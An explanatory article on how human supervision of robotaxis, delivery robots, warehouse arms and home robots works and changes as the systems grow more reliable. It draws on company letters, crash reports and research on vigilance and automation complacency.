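# How human supervision of deployed AI systems changes as they become more reliable

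## What supervising a deployed AI system involves

Embedded AI is software that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a machine. It runs robotaxis, delivery robots, drones, warehouse arms and some home robots. Each of these machines usually enters service with a supervisor, a person whose job is to watch, help or correct a deployed AI system while it works, either beside it or remotely. Makers generally expect each supervisor to cover more machines as the software improves. Whether that is possible depends on what the supervisor does, which differs a good deal between machines.

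A robotaxi's supervisor sometimes has to respond quickly. The car carries passengers through traffic with nobody at the wheel, moves fast, shares the road with people who never agreed to take part, and cannot simply switch itself off in the middle of a junction. The supervisor of a warehouse picking arm, which moves items from a bin into a box for a customer's order, can respond more slowly. The arm stays in one spot, and if it cannot grip a bottle of shampoo, it can hold still until somebody comes. A bad pick usually results in a damaged item or a wrong parcel.

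### Where a device should work, and who handles trouble

Every such device has an operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks it is approved for. For the arm, this might be a range of weights and packaging. For road vehicles, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It gives the example of a truck that may run only in daytime, inside one sea port and along one set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. An edge case is a rare situation that the system's design or training did not adequately cover. Edge cases can easily occur inside the operating domain. For example, a vehicle may be approved for a street but be unable to get past unannounced roadworks there.

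SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. For supervision, the useful difference between the levels is who must respond when something goes wrong. At Level 2, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and corrects it. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. At Level 4, the software also handles its own failures and can stop the vehicle without help, provided it is inside its operating domain. Level 5 removes that condition. A Level 2 car is therefore a supervised system, while a Level 4 car drives itself, even if remote staff respond to its requests for guidance.

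SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the roles that designers intended, not how well anyone fills them. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, and a Level 4 label doesn't show how often the car goes wrong. SAE uses "supervise" only for the human driver at Levels 1 and 2. A broader sense is more useful here, because robotic picking arms have no SAE level but still need people to supervise them.

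### Four supervisory roles

| Role | Who starts the intervention | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | The supervisor, who is already moving the device | Fractions of a second |
| Continuous watching | The supervisor, on seeing a problem | Whatever the hazard leaves, often a second or two in traffic |
| Answering help requests | The device | Seconds to minutes, if the device can wait safely |
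| Reviewing records afterwards | The company, on a schedule or after an incident | Hours to weeks |

In continuous control, a person moves the device from moment to moment. Remote driving is continuous control from a distance, and its main difficulty is delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry into seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in that time. The companies therefore avoid remote driving or keep it very slow. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its staff cannot drive them remotely. Tesla wrote in its letter that direct control is a last resort, that an operator can take over only at 2 mph or less, and that the system then caps the speed at 10 mph.

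In continuous watching, the system does the work and the supervisor decides, without being prompted, when to step in. A familiar example is the safety driver who sits in an automated car during testing or early service. No alert signals a problem, so a supervisor who looks away at the wrong moment may not know there was one. The miss rate, which is the share of a system's failures that its supervisor does not catch in time, tends to rise as failures become rarer and attention slackens. A remote supervisor may have only crude controls, such as a button that stops the vehicle. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, call this remote intervention and distinguish it from driving, because the person overrides the vehicle without steering it.

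A device can ask its supervisor for information, approval or action by sending a help request. The supervisor has no duty to notice anything until the request arrives. *Advice, not control* (2026), from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, describes agents who answer specific requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an answer takes seconds. The deadline is not strict, because a device supervised this way has to remain safe while it waits. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. A picking arm can wait even longer, though the parcel will be late.

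Reviewers check records of what a device has already done. Of the four roles, only this one can uncover a failure that both the device and any watcher missed. The review comes too late to prevent that failure, but the device is usually still in use. According to their letters, Tesla audits selected remote sessions every week, and May Mobility, which runs driverless vehicles for cities and transit agencies, turns sessions that its agents could have handled better into training simulations.

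### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives advice or approval from a distance to a device that keeps control of its own movement. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car still does all the driving. In remote driving, the person does some or all of it in real time.

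*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle processes the person's input. Driving software senses the scene, plans a path, and then operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controls. The equipment on the desk therefore doesn't settle the question. Someone could turn a steering wheel and still only be assisting, if the software treats the movement as a hint that the shadow ahead is harmless and then makes its own decision.

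Some tools fall close to the line between remote assistance and remote driving. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but its letter describes a tool with which a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is off a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Who starts the exchange doesn't distinguish assistance from driving either, because an assistant may act without a request, for instance after noticing a defect in the vehicle.

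Assistance can be risky even though the vehicle can always refuse it. Shi and colleagues point out that if an assistant tells a vehicle that a piece of ground is drivable when the vehicle's software had detected an object there, the vehicle may disregard the object. It is then working outside its operating domain, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. The assistant was only answering a question, but now has to watch the vehicle continuously.

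A wrong answer can also do damage inside the domain. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one such case. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a request asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while children were still boarding. There was no crash.

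All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and the senator's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The doubt is fair, though it does not extend to all dangerous advice. Software can reject a suggested path when its own sensors show a cyclist in the way, but it has much less information for judging advice when it asked for help because it could not interpret the scene. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped because it was uncertain, and the human's answer removed that uncertainty.

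### Three outcomes of a hard situation

A device that encounters a situation it cannot handle may request help, stop safely, or continue without detecting its error.

AI systems often stop when they ask for human help. Motional's robotaxis typically come to a controlled stop, send the remote centre a description of the scene with a proposed plan, and wait for approval or an alternative. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays put and the company may send a field crew, according to Motional's letter. A safe stop is the state a device enters when it cannot continue. For road vehicles the standard term is minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may park on the shoulder or halt in its lane, so the term slightly overstates how safe the stop is. During a major power failure in San Francisco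 in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic because the signals were out, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

An undetected failure is an error that the device does not recognise, so it carries on without stopping or asking for help. For example, a picking arm might lift two items that have stuck together and log one successful pick. No supervisor is alerted, and the customer discovers the mistake. Undetected failures are far more serious on the road. Texas officials said that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and the company's December 2025 recall, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Any case in which the car drove past without asking for help was an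 undetected failure, and a remote agent who only answers requests would have had no reason to look at it. The Austin school district reported the incidents. Its bus in the January case had cameras that film vehicles that fail to stop, according to NTSB.

Some crashes do not fit neatly into any of these outcomes. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked, evidently in response to something, but too late to avoid hitting a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The agent could not have prevented the collision, because it was over before a request for help could have reached anyone. Waymo says its requests for assistance are not meant for avoiding collisions as they happen.

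### Needing help and doing harm

How often a system asks for help or stops safely determines how many supervisors a company needs, but undetected failures create most of the danger. People use "reliability" to describe both, so they mistake a drop in one for a drop in the other.

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as per mile, per hour or per task, and it means little unless it specifies which failures it counts. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 devices, each device asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a supervisor two minutes. The fleet makes 500 requests an hour, which keep an average of about 17 supervisors busy, a figure engineers call the offered load. If an update cuts requests to one per device every ten hours, the load falls to between three and four. But if each device also makes one dangerous undetected error per 10,000 hours,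 and the update doesn't change that rate, the fleet still makes one such error every ten hours.

Requests for help and undetected failures can move in opposite directions. Engineers could quickly cut requests by letting the device proceed at lower confidence, but some of the cases it no longer asked about would become undetected failures. A device that required higher confidence would ask more often and cost more to staff, but it might do less harm.

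All seven firms refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help, and his office argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw count is not material to judging its system. It says its cars ask for extra context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. The count would not show whether a car is safe, and Waymo publishes crash data on that question. But the count is direct evidence of how much the service depends on people, and without it the public cannot check the claim that this dependence is shrinking.

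### From one person per device to a shared pool

Companies usually start with one supervisor for each device, sitting in the vehicle or standing next to the machine. As the system's record improves, the company moves that person to a remote desk or out of the job, and supervisors begin to answer requests from many devices. Before removing the person, the company may set out a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. After handling a request, a Waymo agent returns to a common pool and takes the next one from any car. Devices per supervisor is the number of devices in service divided by the number of supervisors on duty at that moment.

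Wolf and colleagues divide the work that a safety driver used to do among three roles. A remote operator deals with one vehicle at a time, a fleet manager watches many vehicles for trouble, and a field operator goes to the vehicle when remote help fails. They cite the argument that one person cannot help a single vehicle and oversee the fleet at the same time, because each task requires a separate understanding of what is going on.

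Deployments often follow this path, but not always. Motional has a remote assistance centre in Las Vegas, yet its cars typically still run with in-person supervision, according to Markey's office. A company may put people back in the vehicles when it enters a new city or changes its sensors. A warehouse might have a shared pool of supervisors oversee its picking arms from the first day if the worst likely result is a dropped item. The number of devices per supervisor can also rise without any improvement in the devices if a company puts fewer people on each shift.

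## How new products are overseen when they first enter service

Tesla's robotaxi service is the best recent example of a company starting with a supervisor in every vehicle and then removing them. It opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and by autumn 2026 almost none of its cars outside California carried a supervisor. Many other products start differently. Some have only remote help from the start, and driver-assistance systems in private cars rely on the owner to supervise.

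### Tesla's safety monitors

For the first seven months of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, a Tesla employee rode with paying passengers as a safety monitor. Hawkins, transportation editor at The Verge, reported that the monitor sat in the passenger seat in Austin and in the driver's seat in San Francisco, with a kill switch for emergencies. The monitor watched the road continuously through the windscreen. A monitor in the driver's seat can brake and steer normally, while one in the passenger seat can stop the car or lean across and grab the wheel.

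Electrek, a news site that often criticises Tesla, called the launch "smoke and mirrors". It argued that the service was basically Tesla's consumer driver-assistance software with the supervising driver moved to the passenger seat. That accurately describes who had to catch the car's errors. But unlike an ordinary Tesla driver, the monitor had been hired to watch the road, and every passenger could see that someone was doing so.

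Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said repeatedly in 2025 that robotaxi rides without a safety monitor would begin before the end of the year, according to Transport Topics (2026). Public rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reports that only "a few" cars ran without monitors at first, and that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said the proportion would rise over time.

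Transport Topics reported that Tesla's Austin cars had nine crashes in six months of 2025. That count reflects the performance of the car and its human monitor together, so it leaves out crashes that the monitor prevented. Tesla has not published the number of prevented crashes, which an outsider would most need to judge how the car would do alone.

Tesla removed the monitors slowly at first. By July 2026, paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, about 15% of them (380,000) without a monitor, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida as "Ramping Unsupervised". In August, Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project, logged 170 Austin rides in 54 different cars over two weeks, none with a monitor, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless,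 tracking shows*. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that the company had reached nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by October.

The tracker's evidence has weaknesses. Its creator, Ethan McKanna, spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. The project mostly records rides that app users happen to log, and part of the apparent jump in unsupervised cars came from McKanna improving the data. Still, riders' posts also suggested that unsupervised cars had become more common, and Electrek concluded in September that nearly all of Tesla's robotaxi miles outside the Bay Area were now unsupervised.

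Tesla's cars in the Bay Area still have safety drivers. Lambert attributes this to California's rules, which would require Tesla to give the state data it does not want to release. A supervisor's presence can therefore depend as much on a company's legal position as on its confidence in the software.

### What changes when the monitor leaves

"Unsupervised" in Tesla's figures means that nobody in the car is watching the road. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, remote staff still work through a queue of requests from cars and riders, but they cannot connect to a car at will. Removing the person monitoring from inside the car therefore replaced continuous watching with the narrower job of answering help requests.

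In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi at a kerb extension marked off with plastic posts. The car crept forward, reversed, crept forward again, and then drove through the posts. Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, according to The Next Web. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre. If one did, the operator gave the car a bad answer, as in the Austin school bus case. If not, the failure went undetected, and a monitor on board might have been able to stop the car because it hesitated first.

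Elluswamy had told investors in July that the unsupervised cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla has not defined "notable", so outsiders cannot test the claim or tell whether hitting the posts would count as a notable incident.

Remote staff can also cause collisions. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla's crash reports to the US road-safety regulator include one formally classified as a remote operator collision. In the newsletter post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, counted five cases by November in which remote operators had intervened.

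Tesla logs every remote action. If an audit shows that an operator handled a request badly because they lacked knowledge, Tesla takes them off active duty for more coaching. Motional goes further, saying in its letter to Markey that it turns path plans reviewed by its agents into training data so that its cars need less help in future.

### The owner as supervisor

Far more people supervise Teslas from the driver's seat than from the company's offices. Tesla reported 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, in mid-2026, including customers who paid upfront. According to a footnote in the same update, the system requires active driver supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous.

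These owners do the same job as a safety monitor, but without training, pay or a schedule. Tesla's remote operators must have held a licence for at least three years and passed a drug test. They take classroom and driving instruction, work shifts of limited length with mandatory breaks, and go home if they report fatigue. An owner needs a driving licence and a subscription, and can supervise the car late at night after a long day at work.

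Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that a drive can go from normal to fatal within a handful or two of seconds, while a person whose mind has wandered may take tens of seconds to work out what is happening.

Without a shift manager, the main check on the owner is a driver monitoring system, typically a camera that follows the driver's eyes. Koopman argues that if the driver does not respond to an alert, the car should drive more cautiously and then stop somewhere suitable. Owners have found ways to get around these systems, such as wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel so that they appear to be looking at the road. Koopman also describes an apparent trend of people buying advanced driver assistance to get home after drinking.

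Even an attentive driver can handle only some failures. Koopman separates limitations, which a driver can understand and prepare for, from misbehaviours such as a sudden swerve. If a car never responds to traffic lights, the driver knows to handle every one. A car that stops at nearly all of them is arguably more dangerous, because the driver can't predict which one it will miss. Koopman regards a misbehaviour as a design defect if it happens too fast for an ordinary person to correct, and objects to manufacturers blaming the driver for it.

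Critics and Tesla dispute how well the arrangement works. Using federal reports, Motorhead counted 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which Tesla's driver assistance was involved and airbags went off, and it argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with the system in use, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. According to Particle News, researchers reject that comparison because the two figures rely on different ways of counting crashes and because owners use the system more on highways, which are safer. Neither set of numbers measures how the car would perform alone, since owners were supposed to be correcting it throughout.

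On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla gave the second quarter of 2027 as the date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. As Elluswamy described it, owners would add their cars to the robotaxi fleet, which Tesla manages, so the cars would drive unsupervised only where that service already runs.

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so its owner could not supervise it by being ready to steer or brake. Musk said in December 2026 that Tesla would sell a few that month. Tesla staff currently move stuck cars remotely, and the software for owners to do this is unfinished, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

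### Warehouse arms and pavement robots

A picking arm can hold still when its software is uncertain, so it often does not need an attendant beside it. Plus One Robotics, of San Antonio, Texas, sells vision software for arms that sort parcels, along with remote help from workers it calls crew chiefs. If the software cannot separate one parcel from the next, it sends an image to a crew chief, who marks a place to grip or tells the arm to skip the item. Crew chiefs normally answer within seconds, and the deadline is commercial, because a delay may back up the conveyor. The image and answer also provide a labelled example for training the software.

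Pavement delivery robots travel at about walking pace and can stop almost anywhere, but they are harder to leave unsupervised because they move among pedestrians and have to cross roads. In early trials by Starship Technologies, one of the first companies in the business, staff walked beside the robots, and remote operators could take over at difficult spots.

Kiwibot, which delivered food around the University of California, Berkeley, depended heavily on people. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia, paid less than $2 an hour, watched through the robots' cameras and sent each robot a new instruction every five to ten seconds. The company called this "parallel autonomy". The software handled the movement between instructions, but sending instructions that often is closer to driving the robot than to responding to occasional requests for help.

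A stopped robot can still cause trouble. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, described getting stuck in a busy road because a Starship robot, apparently waiting to cross, was blocking the kerb ramp. A remote operator who checked only robots that had sent a request for help would probably have missed the problem.

### A person inside the home robot

With NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, a remote operator may do the whole task. Its maker, 1X, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000 and promised the first US deliveries for 2026. The company said NEO would do some chores by itself. For a chore it had not learned, the owner could book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset would see through the robot's cameras and control its movements.

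An operator controls NEO continuously during sessions that the owner books. The operator may have hours of notice before a session, but during it must react to a slipping glass as quickly as someone holding it would. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person was operating it for everything it did. Loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes.

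1X keeps data from customers' homes to train the robot. Bernt Børnich, its chief executive, told Stern that the company could not improve the product without this data, and that buyers were accepting this as part of the deal. Early buyers are therefore paying for a remote housekeeping service while supplying data that might eventually help the robot do the work without a remote operator.

### Who checked the shopping at Amazon

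Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what each shopper takes, and charges them after they leave. When the software was unsure, a reviewer could look at video of the visit and correct the list of items. A reviewer had much more time than a safety monitor, since a delay only meant a late receipt. Amazon also trained the system on footage that people had labelled.

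The Information reported in 2024 that reviewers had checked about 700 of every 1,000 sales made through Amazon's Just Walk Out system in 2022, against an internal target of 50, and that the work employed more than 1,000 people in India. Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said its staff mainly labelled footage to improve the software and validated only a "small minority" of shopping visits, but it did not give a percentage.

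The two accounts may cover different work. One kind is labelling videos after customers have paid, to help build the next version of the software, and the other is the part of a cashier's job that involves deciding what a shopper took before Amazon can charge for it. The reported 700 could include both, while Amazon's "small minority" seems to cover only the second. Without a breakdown from Amazon, the figure is good evidence that people handled a great deal of footage in 2022, but weaker evidence that the shops could not have charged most customers without them.

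### Why companies launch before the system can work alone

One reason is that companies cannot find all the edge cases in advance. Motional says that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles, and that the share is now about 6% because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. This suggests that the company fixed a common problem, though a falling share does not prove that the total number of requests fell.

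Tesla owners were driving about 29 million miles a day with Full Self-Driving in 2026, according to Particle News. At that rate, they would drive more miles in two hours than the robotaxi fleet had driven unsupervised up to October. Musk had suggested in January that 10 billion miles would be enough data for unsupervised driving. Owners passed that total, but the date for unsupervised driving in their own cars still slipped into 2027.

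Companies also have commercial reasons to launch early and to make the human role look small. Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% on the day it announced rides without monitors, and shares in Uber and Lyft fell by more than 3%, according to Transport Topics. Investors were responding to Tesla removing the monitors, when the public had little evidence about whether the cars were ready.

Defenders of staged release say it is safer to start in a small area with a person watching, then gradually remove that person. They are right about the order. Tesla first put human monitors in its cars, then removed them from a few, and kept its service mostly to low-speed routes in small zones. Launching without monitors would have been more dangerous, and trying to perfect the system in the laboratory first would have left many problems undiscovered.

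This is a reason to employ supervisors, but a company can release a product cautiously and still publish how often supervisors step in. Tesla, like the other firms Markey asked, keeps that number secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed its monitors because the system had improved or because the deadline had arrived.

The harm from this vagueness depends on the product. The charge of misleading customers is most serious for driver assistance, because the customer is the supervisor and may stop watching the road after overestimating the car. Koopman argues that manufacturers have an incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems, and that the confusion makes drivers less attentive. A shopper who wrongly thinks that software alone counted the sandwiches still gets them, but might have objected to a stranger watching the video.

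### What remote staff can see

Companies that use remote staff handle passengers' privacy differently. Motional's agents see only the exterior cameras and get no sound from the cabin. Waymo's agents do some checks on whether a car is occupied or clean. May Mobility records its agents' screens during shifts but does not keep the raw data streamed from the vehicle after a session ends.

A home robot's operator has to see the room to do the job. 1X says that its operators connect only with the owner's permission, that owners can put rooms off limits and have the software blur people, and that lights on the robot show when a person is in control. These protections are useful, but blurring people does not hide private objects, such as a prescription on the kitchen table. Guests, children and cleaners may also appear on camera without having agreed to it.

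Recordings create a further risk because more people may handle them later. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that images from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media after contractors received them for labelling. The manufacturer, iRobot, replied that the images came from special development robots that carried a label warning of video recording, and that their users had agreed to send it data. The woman's consent to recording did not prevent the leak, which happened after the images had left iRobot.

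## Why people watch less well as failures become rarer

A safety driver's job is to stop a car's errors from becoming crashes. How many errors get through depends on how often the car fails and how often the driver fails to correct it. For any system that a person watches continuously, the basic relation is:

harmful failures per mile = failures per mile × miss rate

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the test car and its supervisor as one system. Its total failure rate includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. They count a failure as a miss if the supervisor does not deal with it successfully, whether by never noticing it, braking too late or steering the wrong way.

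People tend to miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer, so halving the failure rate tends to reduce harm by less than half. For a while, the miss rate may rise faster than the failure rate falls, which would increase the total harm.

### The valley of degraded supervision

The figures below are illustrative, not measurements. They describe one car at three points in its development.

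| Stage | Failure rate | Miss rate | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | One per 1,000 miles | 1% | One per 100,000 miles |
| Middle | One per 10,000 miles | 20% | One per 50,000 miles |
| Late | One per 1 million miles | 80% | One per 1.25 million miles |

Between the early and middle stages the software becomes ten times more reliable, but the supervisor becomes twenty times more likely to miss a failure, so the car does harm twice as often. By the late stage the supervisor misses four failures out of five, but the car is 12.5 times safer than it was at the start.

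Koopman and Osyk use the term "valley of degraded supervision" for the middle range of reliability, where a car fails too seldom to keep its supervisor alert but often enough to be dangerous. They argue that when a car fails every few minutes, the supervisor stays alert because the next failure is always close, and the main risks are fatigue and choosing the wrong correction. Beyond the valley, the car is almost safe enough without a supervisor, and even a fairly disengaged one can handle the remaining failures, especially if the car detects most of them and gives a warning.

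Suppose a safety driver covers 100 miles per shift and works five shifts a week. At the early stage in the table, the driver has to correct the car about once every two weeks. At the middle stage that happens about once every five months, and at the late stage about once in 40 years, so a driver could spend a whole career without seeing the car fail.

The valley must end eventually, because a supervisor cannot miss more than 100% of failures. Once the car in the table fails less than once per 100,000 miles, it does less harm with its supervisor asleep than it did at the start with an attentive one. Any valley in this example must lie between one failure per 1,000 miles and one per 100,000. There might also be no valley. If the supervisor at the middle stage missed 5% of failures instead of 20%, harmful failures would fall to one per 200,000 miles, and the car would become steadily safer.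 Koopman and Osyk drew their own curves from hypothetical data, so the curves show that a valley can exist but not how deep it is for any real fleet.

The miss rate can also rise because the remaining errors are harder to catch, even if supervisors stay just as alert. Engineers are likely to fix the common and obvious errors first, which may leave errors that are sudden or hard to spot.

Koopman and Osyk think it is a dangerous mistake to relax supervision while a car improves from immature to moderately good, even though doing so seems natural and companies have a commercial reason for it. They want companies to train safety drivers more and check their alertness more strictly during that period, and to relax only when the car on its own is nearly as safe as an ordinary human driver. They also say that a safety case for road testing should show that the car's pattern of failures is one a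 person can supervise, which a low failure rate does not establish.

### Monitoring a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine switched.

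Parasuraman and colleagues compared steady with changing reliability, so their result is better evidence about the effect of predictability than about the effect of rare failures. They also found that when monitoring was the only task, people did it very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. That is mildly encouraging for safety drivers, whose only official job is to monitor the car. It also suggests that much of the danger comes from whatever competes for their attention, such as a phone.

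Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested the effect of rarity more directly. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures, and one part of the research measured whether they would catch the only automation failure in three sessions. People trusted the system more and monitored it less well as it became more reliable, and their monitoring also got worse as they gained experience with it. This suggests that long exposure to a car that behaves well could make safety drivers worse at watching it, so a company's most experienced safety drivers may not be its best.

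### Searching for something that is seldom there

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment on the same problem, modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Researchers now call this the low-prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from its surroundings. It did raise the criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift for a psychology experiment. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable difference from novices. The true shift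 is probably smaller than 1.8, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results, a common sign of publication bias.

The meta-analysis found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with such feedback. They suggest that people mostly learn from the feedback that they were right to report nothing, and so learn that targets are rare. A safety driver probably learns something similar by finding, at each uneventful junction, that there was no need to brake.

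People can also become less alert to a rare kind of target while staying alert to a more common one. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments in which people watched continuously for two targets, one rarer than the other. They missed the rarer one more often and took longer to find it. General tiredness would have affected both targets, so it cannot explain the difference. In Koopman's hypothetical driving example, a car has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row, and hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the next one. The same driver may still watch the car closely at motorway exits, where it often gets confused.

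The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with much rarer targets. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. For items exactly at those two cut-offs, multiplying frequency by miss rate gives about 8 missed items per 10,000 bags for the more common item and 11 for the rarer one, so the item that was nearly seven times rarer would get through slightly more often. This calculation is rough, and the values chosen favour that result, since every ultra-rare item appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Still, it shows that human miss rates can climb about as fast as targets become scarce.

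Some of these misses may occur because people see the target but press the wrong button out of habit. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which Fleck and Mitroff reduced the low-prevalence effect by letting people correct their last answer. An undo button could therefore help people who check parcel images, but it would be of little use to a safety driver, who may have only two or three seconds to act.

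### Looking straight at the obstacle

The best driving experiments on this question come largely from researchers at Volvo Cars. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom took part in the two most relevant here. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same 76 drivers' reactions in detail.

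Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, though a safety driver in the back seat was operating it. For 30 minutes it followed another car faultlessly, at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead, leaving the driver roughly three seconds to react. The test car did not brake or give any warning.

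The researchers told all the drivers beforehand that the system had limits and needed their supervision, and most had received classroom training that gave objects in the lane as an example. Reminders appeared whenever drivers looked away too much, and these kept their eyes on the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, all with their eyes on the object.

Pipkorn and colleagues found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded to an obstacle. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel. The clearest difference was that only drivers who reported high trust in the system's ability to handle the obstacle crashed. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They had seen the obstacle but had not realised that they had to avoid it themselves.

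Drivers reported their trust after the event, so someone who had just hit a rubbish bag might well have said that they expected the car to stop, whatever they had believed beforehand. The experiment also tested only one level of reliability, so it cannot show how the miss rate changes as failures become rarer. It did find a miss rate of 28% for a single, visible obstacle after just half an hour of perfect driving, among people who knew that researchers were observing them. That result makes the 20% in the table's middle stage plausible.

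### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people slow or unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to specify and must leave the rest to the operator. Designers also ask the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails, which assumes that a person can stay attentive for hours to something that almost never goes wrong.

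Bainbridge argued that people stay skilled at controlling a process, and aware of its current state, by controlling it. An operator who has only been watching will be out of practice when the machine fails and may not know how the trouble started. Failures also tend to happen in unusual conditions, when the operator needs more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

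Driving research supports part of this. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers avoided obstacles with either manual or automatic steering. Drivers who had to take over from the automatic steering drove less steadily afterwards and came closer to a collision. Because this happened within one experiment, it reflects a temporary loss of feel for the car rather than skill lost over years without practice. Most of today's safety drivers learned to drive before automation and still have plenty of skill that they could lose. Bainbridge observed the same of the plant operators of her time, who had learned by running the process manually, and warned that their successors would not have that background.

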